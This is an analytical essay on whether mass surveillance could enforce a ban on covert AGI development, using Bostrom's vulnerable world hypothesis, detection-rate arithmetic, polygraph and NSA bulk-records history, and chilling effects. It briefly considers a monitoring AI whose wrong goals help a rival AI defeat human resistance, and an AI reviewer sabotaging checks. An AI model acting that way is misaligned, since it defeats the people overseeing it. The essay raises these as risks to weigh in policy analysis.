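Bostrom writes that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it would have cost about $1.08 trillion, or 1.2% of that year's output of about $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The claim holds for 2019 only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and puts output at roughly $135 trillion. Growth and inflation have since brought the share at market exchange rates down to about 1%.

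Bostrom offers the $140 as an example rather than an estimate, and it matters more than the choice of exchange rate. It comes to 38 cents a day for the tag, data connection, software and officers. Human review need not be the largest expense. If officers spent ten minutes a month on each person, the world would need about 8.6 million of them. Paying each officer $15,000 a year would use about $17 of the $140, although more frequent false alarms would raise the cost.

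The software's cost is harder to estimate, but it is falling quickly. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen 13-fold a year. If the cost of interpreting video fell at the same rate, a system that was a hundred times too expensive would become affordable in under two years. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, though that assumes it works as claimed.

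States have already adopted parts of such a system. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has dramatically reduced the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, warns that the technology for industrial-scale observation is already widely used. American federal agencies, for example, can legally buy bulk data that links anonymous social media accounts to real people. These methods rely on records that people leave behind, so they reveal much less about someone working offline than a camera worn around their neck would.

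#### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks it may be too late to start building the Panopticon once the danger is clear. He imagines a biology laboratory publishing a result and, a week later, a blogger explaining how to use it for mass destruction. The authorities might have days or even hours to respond, while the Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable.

A government could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom concedes that this could make oppression more likely, because a later government might switch it on for its own purposes. One safeguard would be to require several independent organisations to approve its use. He also argues that building it carefully in calm times might be less dangerous than rushing to build it during a crisis.

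Bostrom makes a conditional claim, that a general ability to survive black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing and global governance. He calls this a reason to develop them, which other reasons might outweigh, and does not judge the overall balance. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are well known, and warns readers not to infer that they are weak. Readers often take his argument as a recommendation. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* reported a talk in which he presented the idea, but also quoted him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

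### Whether covert AGI fits the argument

If a small team could build a superintelligence that killed everyone, the danger would be much like that from Bostrom's five people with a pathogen. Extreme harm would be moderately easy to cause, as in Type-1. But most people who secretly built AGI would have different motives. They would hope to cure diseases, become rich or prove that they could do it, and they would expect to survive.

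That makes covert AGI resemble a Type-0 vulnerability, where nobody intends any harm. Bostrom introduces this type with two episodes from nuclear history. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, they calculated that a hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Humanity was lucky that the mistake was about the bomb's yield and not about igniting the atmosphere.

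However, covert AGI is not strictly Type-0. In a Type-0 case, the key actors would go ahead even if they coordinated well, because they all think the benefits outweigh the risks. A ban on AGI exists because many people think the risks outweigh the benefits, and someone who builds it in secret disagrees with them.

Bostrom himself mentions superintelligence under Type-2a, in a footnote about a race between developers. The leader may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. This situation fits companies and states better than lone researchers. Monitoring citizens would not remove a government's incentive to race, and Bostrom suspects such monitoring could worsen conflicts between states.

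Small-scale AGI therefore combines the widespread ability of Type-1 with motives that ordinary people share. Bostrom's typology has no separate place for that combination.

#### More people to stop, but easier to influence

The number of potential builders is much larger when it includes people with good intentions. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that cannot be deterred. The table applies a rate of one in a million to 10 million people with basic technical knowledge of AI, and compares the result with the number of people who would build AGI for ordinary reasons. The figures for AGI builders are illustrative assumptions.

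| | People who want destruction | People who want AGI |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic skills | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share who would try if it were legal | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
| Number who would try | 10 | 100,000 |
| Share whom law and persuasion stop | 0% | 99% |
| Number still trying | 10 | 1,000 |

Even if the law and persuasion stopped 99% of would-be AGI builders, those remaining would outnumber the people who want destruction by a hundred to one. These measures would have to stop 99.99% to make the two groups equal in size. Most of the remaining thousand would lack the talent to succeed, but the enforcer would not know which ones.

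Well-meaning people can also cause a disaster because their judgments differ. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 1,000 people can build AGI, all of them want what is best for humanity, and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly concluding that building it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. To bring that chance down to 1%, each person's chance of error would have to be about one in 100,000.

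An enforcer does have more ways to influence such people. Prison frightens someone who hopes to enjoy the benefits of AGI, and evidence of danger may change the mind of someone who wants to help humanity. They might also accept the argument of the unilateralist's curse, that if 999 equally informed people have decided not to go ahead, the thousandth has good reason to suspect their own judgment is wrong.

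Some builders might understand the danger and accept it. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a universe full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to bring it about. Bostrom mentions a more ordinary motive. Someone who cares most about people alive today, many of whom are dying of old age, might accept a considerable risk for faster medical progress. More evidence of danger might not dissuade either of them, although the threat of prison could still deter the second.

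#### Whether people agree on what to forbid

Bostrom's argument supports a power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Almost everyone condemns destroying a city, but many people want AGI, and companies openly try to build it. Supporters of a ban can reply that almost everyone opposes risking human extinction. But people disagree about whether building AGI carries that risk, and a Panopticon that enforced the ban would impose one answer to a disputed scientific question.

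A disaster might settle the dispute. In the easy nukes story, the public supports extreme measures after a few cities are destroyed. Bostrom doubts that such support will appear when a danger gives no clear warning. A weak AGI that caused serious but limited damage could provide that warning. But if the first clear evidence were a superintelligence that nobody could stop, the warning would come too late.

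The hardware trend may give an enforcer more time to prepare than Bostrom's blogger would. On the assumptions used earlier, 16 H100s become enough for a dangerous system in about 7 years, and a single graphics card in about 11. If the Panopticon took ten years to build, it would come too late for the 16 H100s, and it would be ready for the single graphics card only if work began within about a year. A sudden discovery of a much more efficient method would leave even less time.

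#### What the tag would see

According to Bostrom, how feasible it is to intercept a dangerous act depends on how long the act takes, how visible it is and whether observers can distinguish it from innocent behaviour. The time needed to build AGI makes interception more feasible, since a training run might last months, whereas someone in the easy nukes scenario could assemble a bomb quickly.

It does worse on the other two counts. The camera would record a person typing code, but an officer would have to tell a forbidden training method from a student's exercise or lawful research on a small model. After starting a run, the researcher could leave the room for weeks while AI agents, which do not wear tags, continued the work. The enforcer would therefore also have to monitor the computer.

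Bostrom briefly suggests a narrower system, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. He proposes it as an alternative to locking up people who, according to unreliable indicators, might attack a city. A still milder policy would only keep such people away from the equipment they would need for an attack.

For AGI, the list might start with known experts. At $140 per person per year, tags would cost about $10 million a year for the 70,000 people who attend leading AI conferences and about $1.4 billion for 10 million people with basic skills, so money would not be the main obstacle. Bostrom thinks screening works best soon after an invention, while only specialists can use it, and can allow time for broader protection. A list of AI experts would likewise become less useful once AI systems could do the research.

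### Whether the danger justifies the remedy

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had not seen anyone present data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. He also worries that planning around very unlikely but extreme scenarios leads to bad policy, much as lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law.

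Researchers have measured how quickly the compute needed for a given AI capability falls. These measurements track benchmark performance rather than harm. Someone who thinks AGI would be dangerous can use them to estimate when small groups will be able to build it, but they are not evidence that AGI would be dangerous.

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer (2022) argues that few people want a global catastrophe, and that fewer still have both the knowledge and the means to cause one. Terrorists who use violence to achieve some other goal may be open to negotiation. Groups that want destruction for its own sake are harder to influence, but probably smaller and less competent. Very destructive acts already seem possible, yet they still have not happened. Brewer infers that such acts are harder than they look, that the people who want them are less capable than we imagine,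 or that existing defences work better than we imagine.

This is a good objection to Bostrom's residual, but it is weaker for AGI, because someone building AGI could cause a catastrophe without wanting to. Brewer's point about negotiation is more useful here, because a government could give people who want AGI for its benefits a reason to wait by offering them a share in what a safe, authorised project eventually produces.

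The lack of disasters so far is also weak evidence about new technologies. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) observes that people find dangerous weapons when they understand enough to know where to look, and rarely by chance. In 1945 the American admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, was certain that the atomic bomb would not work. His knowledge of ordinary explosives had not prepared him for a weapon that relied on different physics.

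Brewer also doubts that universal monitoring could work in practice. It would have to cover the whole world, because attackers could move to any country that stayed out. People might neglect other protections if they trusted it too much. It would discourage unusual ideas even if good people ran it, and would make totalitarian rule more likely if worse people did. Brewer concludes, with little confidence in the details, that the disadvantages probably outweigh the benefits.

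Defenders of open inquiry object that surveillance might keep a society from discovering its best protections. Vaccines, better masks or changes to the immune system could counter an engineered disease without surveillance. If every dangerous technology has such a countermeasure, faster research in many fields raises the chance of finding the countermeasure before the technology, or soon enough afterwards. Restrictions might delay countermeasures as well as dangerous technologies, and law-abiding researchers would leave a forbidden field sooner than people who meant harm.

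Inventing an antidote at the same time as the weapon would not be enough, however, because the antidote has to reach everyone it is meant to protect, while an attacker may need to use the weapon only once. With AGI, the antidote would be a reliable way to control a superintelligence, and supporters of a ban want to delay development until someone finds one. The objection is strongest against a ban so broad that it discourages research on control, because such a ban would delay the discovery needed to lift it.

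The monitoring system could itself become a dangerous AI. Bostrom describes software that only flags behaviour for human officers. A guardian AI like Goertzel's Nanny would also do the officers' work. If its goals were wrong, the surveillance meant to stop a rival AI would help it defeat human resistance.

### Better surveillance, or less need for it

Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. He sees a continuum between the two. Where someone stands on it depends largely on whether they think researchers will eventually discover cheap, simple "recipes for ruin".

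Nielsen calls Bostrom's remedy extreme and is not sure its benefits would outweigh its harms, but he asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty. He proposes the goal of "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. The guarantees would be mathematical where possible and would otherwise rest on strong practical safeguards. Nielsen prefers this goal to provably safe AI, because a safe design does not help if bad actors build an unsafe one. He also thinks one organisation can monopolise surveillance more easily than computing.

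Nielsen is somewhat encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to do much less harm. This is weak evidence that an AGI enforcer would do little harm, because it would need powers of search and arrest that Apple does not have. His better reason for hope is that governments have usually designed surveillance with little outside oversight, so there may be many safeguards they have never tried. He does not offer a design, and someone would have to show that one could work before relying on it.

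The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests two more modest measures as additions to Bostrom's. One is to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the technology trees in strategy games. A car mechanic who knows how the parts of an engine work together knows where to look, and does not need to monitor every part. Governments could similarly use a map of technologies to identify which lines of research lead to a black ball, restrict those, and leave the rest alone.

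For AGI, such a map would identify the discoveries that could make small computers sufficient. It would be very useful to an enforcer, but just as useful to a covert researcher. Bostrom warns that studying risks can itself spread dangerous information. The map would also be hard to draw, because researchers cannot yet say whether AGI needs a new idea, let alone which one. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong to call technical problems impossible, and thinks sceptics should have to prove that the map cannot be made.

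His other proposal is to reduce the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism and helping people abandon extreme beliefs. He names the idea after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation, and that expanding surveillance could therefore create more of them.

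A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens, and by Bostrom's reckoning even halving the residual would reduce the risk only slightly. The effect could matter more for AGI, because breaking the ban does not require hatred of humanity. A programmer who had never thought of building AGI might try to build it in protest at having to wear a camera around their neck. If monitoring provoked one in a thousand of the 10 million people with basic AI skills to do this, the enforcer would have to stop 10,000 more people.

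## How reliable detection must be and how many innocent people it flags

An enforcer who has to stop thousands of people will miss some of them. How many it can afford to miss depends on four quantities. Let k be the number of attempts to build a rival AGI each year, and T the number of years the blocking mandate lasts. Let d be the detection probability, meaning the chance that the enforcer finds an attempt and stops it in time, and q the chance that an undetected attempt succeeds. The expected number of successes over the whole period is

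E = kTq(1 − d)

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year for 30 years, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding if undetected (q = 1%). Without enforcement, the expected number of successes, E, is six out of 600 attempts. Catching 90% of attempts lowers E to 0.6. The chance of at least one success is roughly 1 − e^(−E), so the ban still has a 45% chance of failing. Catching 99% lowers that chance to about 6%. To lower it to about 1%, the enforcer must keep E below 0.01, which requires catching about 99.8% of attempts, or missing only about one in the entire 30 years.

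The requirement eases quickly under kinder assumptions.

| Assumptions | Attempts a year (k) | Years (T) | Chance of success (q) | Successes without enforcement | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 | 30 | 1% | 6 | 99.8% |
| Shorter mandate | 20 | 10 | 1% | 2 | 99.5% |
| Fewer attempts | 2 | 30 | 1% | 0.6 | 98.3% |
| Harder task | 20 | 30 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 98.3% |
| All three together | 2 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 50% |
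| Many more attempts | 1,000 | 30 | 1% | 300 | 99.997% |

All these inputs are guesses. There is no data on attempts to break the ban because it doesn't exist yet, and k depends partly on d, because people who expect to be caught may not try. T depends on how long researchers take to learn to control a superintelligence. The least certain input is q, which is probably tiny while small actors lack the hardware and rises as methods improve. If q were 0.01% in the first decade, 0.1% in the second and 1% in the third, the last decade would contribute 90% of the expected successes. In the first decade, catching half of all attempts would keep the expected number of successes down to 0.01. A mediocre detection system is good enough when q is low, which is another argument for restricting research early.

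A high overall detection rate can also be misleading, because the people who evade detection are likely to be the most capable. Suppose 19 of the 20 yearly attempts come from amateurs with no chance of success, and one comes from an expert with a 20% chance. If the enforcer catches every amateur and 90% of the experts, it stops 99.5% of attempts. But an average of 0.6 attempts still succeed over 30 years, as many as in the starting case at 90% detection. In the formula, q must be the chance of success among the attempts the enforcer misses, which is 20% in this example.

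Stopping an attempt in time is harder than discovering it. Discussing agreements between states, Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that learning of a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. Such a discovery should not count towards d.

An enforcer would also struggle to measure its detection rate. To be 95% confident that the rate exceeds 99.8%, testers would have to stage about 1,800 mock projects, and the system would have to catch every one. The mock projects would have to resemble real ones, including those that use tricks the testers have not thought of.

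### How many flags are correct

An enforcer could catch every offender by investigating everybody. What limits it is the number of innocent people it can investigate. Let N be the number of people screened, B the number of offenders among them, s the share of offenders that the screening flags, and f the false alarm rate, the share of innocent people it flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = sB / (sB + f(N − B))

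The table assumes that there are 20 offenders and, generously, that the screening flags them all. It also assumes, as before, that one investigator can check 50 people a year.

| | Everyone in the world | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 8 billion | 70,000 |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Innocent people flagged | 8 million | 700 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.00025% (1 in 400,000) | 2.8% (1 in 36) |
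| Investigators needed to clear the flags in a year | 160,000 | 14 |

Screening only experts produces ten times as many mistakes per person as screening everyone worldwide, but the people it flags are far more likely to be offenders, because offenders make up a much larger share of the people screened. For half of the people flagged by worldwide screening to be offenders, its false alarm rate would have to fall to one in 400 million.

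Targeted monitoring loses its advantage when offenders are not on the list. If ten of the 20 offenders are self-taught programmers whom nobody listed, the enforcer can catch at most half, however well it monitors the other ten. In the starting case, that means an expected three successes. Targeted monitoring therefore tends to fail because it misses offenders, while universal monitoring tends to fail because it flags millions of innocent people, which makes the offenders hard to pick out.

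A false alarm rate also has to specify a time period. If the 0.1% applied to each day instead of each year, the worldwide system would produce almost three billion false alarms a year, flagging the average person about once every three years. A system that watches continuously, like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, would need a daily rate far below 0.1%.

### What happened with polygraphs

American security agencies have faced this problem for decades when looking for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates it with an example of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. The report assumes a test with an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and considers this better than real polygraph screening can achieve. Examiners can choose how strong a reaction counts as failing.

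| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the committee that reviewed the evidence, called both outcomes unacceptable in the opening statement at the news conference on the findings (*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, 2002). Even the suspicious setting would be far too weak for a ban on AGI, because missing 20% of attempts would let through 1.2 successes in the starting case.

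The same kind of test can be useful in a police investigation, where a larger share of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council considers a weaker test, with an accuracy of 0.80, that catches half of all liars. If half of the suspects are guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. If only one person in 1,000 is guilty, the figure drops to 0.4%. The rarity of offenders affects the result much more than how accurate the test is or how it is set. An AGI enforcer would therefore learn far more from an interview or a lie detector when testing someone whom a colleague had already reported than when testing someone picked from a list of 70,000.

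Passing a polygraph test is also weak evidence of innocence. The council judged that three tests during the 15 years FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage. It was also concerned to find that some officials in several agencies believed passing cleared a person of suspicion, because that belief can lead an agency to relax its other precautions.

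False alarms can do lasting damage to the people flagged. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. In 2006, after the council's findings, the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped using the polygraph to screen staff without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Supporters can still point to deterrence and confessions. Fienberg accepted that the tests may have such effects, but noted that these effects depend on people believing the polygraph works.

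### Checking again

Doctors screen for rare diseases despite similar odds because they don't operate on everyone with a positive result. A woman with a suspicious mammogram has a biopsy, which is more accurate but too invasive to perform on everybody. An enforcer could likewise use software to screen everyone, have a person review the flagged cases, and search homes only as the last step.

An appendix to the National Research Council study explains that when each check covers only the people flagged by the previous one, the false alarm rates multiply. If software flags 8 million innocent people and two further stages each clear 99% of those who reach them, 80,000 remain after the first of these stages and 800 after the second. But the detection rates multiply too. If each of the three stages recognises 90% of the offenders who reach it, only 73% are arrested, and the enforcer misses about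 five of the 20 offenders.

Running several checks on everyone and investigating anybody flagged by at least one catches more offenders but also flags more innocent people. Three independent checks that each catch 90% of offenders together miss only one in 1,000, which is good enough for the starting case. If each check wrongly flags 1% of innocent people, the number of innocent suspects among the 70,000 experts rises from 700 with one check to about 2,080 with three. An enforcer could run these checks first and then investigate each suspect carefully, but detection would remain reliable enough only if the investigators wrongly cleared no more than about one offender in 1,500.

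Repeating checks over time helps in the same way. A monthly check with a 41% chance of finding a project would find 99.8% of year-long projects if each check's result were independent of the others.

That condition often fails, because different checks make the same mistakes. Monitoring internet traffic, keeping records of rented chips and intercepting messages all miss someone who works offline on old hardware. If 5% of projects are like that, adding more such checks or repeating them every month cannot raise detection above 95%. The starting case is then left with 0.3 expected successes, or a 26% chance that at least one project succeeds.

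False alarms can be correlated too. A doctoral student testing a lawful training method on a small model may look suspicious to code-scanning software, chip-monitoring software, and an official who knows a little about AI. If a tenth of the 8 million people flagged were doing lawful work like this, and no later stage could tell it from forbidden work, 800,000 would still be under suspicion at the end, instead of 800.

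*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends combining imperfect tools so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. A follow-up check is most useful when it adds new information, as a biopsy does. The council knew of no such check for people who fail a polygraph. Investigators looking for covert AGI work are better placed, because a search can find code, data and half-trained models, whereas a spy's disloyalty may exist only in the spy's head. Researchers can remove that advantage by encrypting their files.

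### What bulk telephone records found

From late 2001 the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk to look for terrorists. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Analysts needed a reasonable suspicion about a number before they could search for it. They could then see its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single suspicious number would lead to about a million others.

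In *Statement of David Medine*, Medine (2014) told Congress about the findings of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that he chaired. After studying classified files, the Board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

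The intelligence agencies cited 12 cases as successes. In most, the records added details about people already under investigation, and those details largely repeated what the FBI had learned by other means. In some, the records showed that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved investigators from chasing false leads. The Board recommended ending the programme, although two of its five members disagreed with parts of the analysis.

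Congress replaced it in 2015 with a narrower version, in which telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to approved numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the agency still received 434 million records in 2018, relating to more than 19 million telephone numbers. The programme led to 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. According to *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020), the FBI vetted one person after one of those two reports and took no further action, while the other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019.

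Defenders of bulk collection can fairly reply that intelligence work is cumulative, so a source can be useful without supplying the decisive clue, and that an enforcer with no better source might want even a weak one. But the method would be less suited to finding covert AGI projects than it was to finding terrorists, because it starts from a known suspect and follows that person's contacts, while the hardest AGI case is an unknown person who works alone.

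### What cheap AI review changes

Software that interprets text and code should do better than a polygraph or a list of telephone calls. The classifiers that AI companies run on users' requests offer some evidence. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its classifiers for questions about weapons such as chemical agents cut the success rate of simulated attempts to bypass its model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. In 2026 it described a newer version that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. This version runs a check that uses little computing power on every conversation and a more intensive one on those that look suspicious.

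These results are impressive, but the 0.05% false-alarm rate applies to each conversation. Someone who has 1,000 conversations a year would face a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. A company can tolerate this rate because a wrongly refused question takes up only a minute of a user's time. The rate would be much harder to accept if each alarm could lead to a visit from an investigator. The 4.4% miss rate comes from simulated attacks, because confirmed real attacks are too rare to measure it well. It is also more than 20 times the highest miss rate an AGI enforcer could tolerate in the starting case.

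AI could make it much cheaper to follow up on people who are flagged. If an investigator costs $100,000 a year and checks 50 people in that time, each case costs $2,000, and clearing 8 million innocent people costs $16 billion. If an AI could review a person's files for $5, the total would be $40 million. It could also read a project's whole history instead of one suspicious fragment, and so clear many people without an interview. Handling 8 million false alarms would then be administratively feasible, but it would still mean searching the files of that many innocent people.

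Offenders would be so rare that even a very accurate reviewer could accuse far more innocent people than offenders. If there were 20 offenders among 8 billion people, a reviewer that wrongly accused one innocent person in a million would accuse about 8,000 innocent people, or 400 for each offender.

Using AI to review researchers' work would not remove the ambiguity of ordinary programming, because the files may not show whether the work is allowed. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a training program may run on 16 H100s for about a week without approval but needs approval to run longer, even though its code is the same in both cases. Whether a new training method counts as restricted research can depend on how well it would work in a much larger model, which even its inventor may not know.

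Scher adds that an AI reviewer might try to sabotage the checks, and that inspectors would need to confirm that the right review takes place every time. Using one model at every stage would also bring back correlated errors, because a trick that deceived one copy would probably deceive them all.

### How many inspections are enough

No calculation can show that 0.01 expected successes is the right target. A government that accepted 0.1 would need a detection probability of 98.3% instead of 99.8%. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over a similar choice when they tried to ban all nuclear tests.

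Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In 1958, an international conference of experts concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The experts left it unclear how to decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

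For years the United States asked for 20 on-site inspections a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow offered three in August 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961. Late in 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three, believing that the Americans had proposed two to four. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces this belief to informal conversations, held without an interpreter, with the American negotiator, Arthur Dean. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, which the Kennedy administration had considered enough to deter cheating. By February 1963 the administration was asking for seven, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

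The American sampling rule implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, the three proposals would have given these chances of visiting the site of a secret test:

| Visits a year | One secret test | At least one of ten secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 89% |
| 7 | 7% | 52% |
| 3 | 3% | 26% |

Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the true chances were probably better. But seismology could not establish whether 52% was enough to deter Moscow, or 26% too little. Daley concludes that the choice of three or seven inspections was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Opponents of a ban stressed that a cheat might muffle an explosion in a huge underground cavity, while supporters stressed how difficult that would be and what would happen if the cheat were caught. Both sides made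 technical claims, but the science did not determine how reliable detection had to be. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, with opponents of an agreement treating every imaginable way to evade it as proof that it cannot be verified.

The governments never agreed on a number of inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow any, and the treaty signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left underground tests legal.

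During the talks, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that having no test ban would be riskier for the United States than having an imperfect one. Supporters of a ban on AGI can make the same argument. Catching 90% of attempts would fall far short of 99.8%, but in the starting case it would still reduce the expected number of rival AGIs from six to 0.6. McNamara could accept some cheating because the United States could still have responded after one hidden Soviet test. An enforcer who believes that a single rival superintelligence would kill everyone has much less reason to accept 90%.

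## What monitoring does to science, rights and political power

If a 90% detection rate is not enough, an enforcer has to watch more people more closely, and almost all of them will have done nothing wrong. Some will be wrongly suspected. People may also give up lawful work or reading for fear of being flagged, and whoever controls the monitoring can use it against political opponents.

### Scientists under suspicion

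The US Justice Department investigated individual researchers on a large scale under its China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and aimed to stop economic espionage for China. Prosecutors accused many of the academics they charged of failing to tell their funding agencies about jobs or money from China, rather than of spying.

In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants, though many of the rest were abroad or awaiting trial. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets.

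Several prominent cases against academics collapsed. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, went on trial in 2021 on charges of hiding a part-time post in Beijing from NASA. FBI agents had watched Hu and his son for nearly two years, and an agent admitted in court that he had used false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. The jury could not agree, and the judge then acquitted Hu. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after arresting him. A jury convicted Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three of the convictions and an appeals court threw out the fourth.

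The programme had successes too. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet engine technology, and another convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his Chinese funding. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the programme, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions to prosecute, but accepted that it had created an impression of bias.

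The China Initiative also affected many scientists who had not been charged. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 72% felt unsafe and more than a third felt unwelcome, according to Phys.org's *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023). A summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, adds that 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after the initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China.

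These figures are better evidence that fear was widespread than of what caused it. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022 (Xinhua, 2023), when the pandemic had increased hostility towards Asian Americans. It had no earlier round for comparison, and frightened people may have been more willing to answer. Two of its authors also chaired a committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns on the issue. The departures are stronger evidence than the opinions, but Chinese universities were offering better salaries and laboratories in the same years, and most China-born scientists still intended to stay.

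Some of that experience would probably carry over to AI. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Under MIRI's draft agreement, American and Chinese officials would interview such researchers, who might have reason to fear both governments.

The comparison is weaker as a measure of the losses a ban would cause. The China Initiative left the research legal, so the United States lost lawful work whenever a scientist gave up. A ban on AGI is meant to make some people give up, so the loss is only the lawful work they abandon as well, such as medical AI or research on controlling superintelligence. That loss could be large if researchers cannot tell which work is banned, because cautious people will also avoid lawful work that resembles it.

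Clear rules and generous funding can limit the damage monitoring does to research. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its controls on people who work with dangerous pathogens, and scientists knew which organisms were on the list. In a 2010 paper in *PNAS*, Beatrice Dias and colleagues found that research on anthrax and Ebola had grown, with more papers and more new authors in both fields. But each million dollars of federal funding produced only a fifth to a half as many papers as before. Some of that drop may be the usual result of a sudden rise in funding, and some may be due to the burden of complying with the controls.

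### What the public stops reading

Universal monitoring could discourage people who have no connection with AI research from doing lawful things, because they fear the consequences of being watched. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the agency collected. This gave researchers a date on which many people learned of surveillance that already existed.

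In a 2016 study of Wikipedia, the legal scholar Jon Penney compared monthly views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after June 2013. Views had been rising, but they fell abruptly by 20–30%, depending on the method of analysis, and then kept declining. Articles on other subjects showed no similar drop.

The timing alone cannot prove that fear caused the fall, because news also sends people to these articles. Fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 both raised interest shortly before the disclosures, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. Penney excluded the article on Hamas, whose traffic the Gaza fighting had distorted, and still found a fall. But his evidence came from one event, one country's news and a few dozen articles, and it could not show who had stopped reading or why.

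Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker addressed part of this problem by studying Google searches. They asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the government, then compared searches across 11 countries. Searches for the terms rated risky fell after June 2013. A general decline in searching is an unlikely explanation because the study compared risky terms with harmless ones, but this method cannot show whether the drop came from frightened students or from terrorists becoming more careful.

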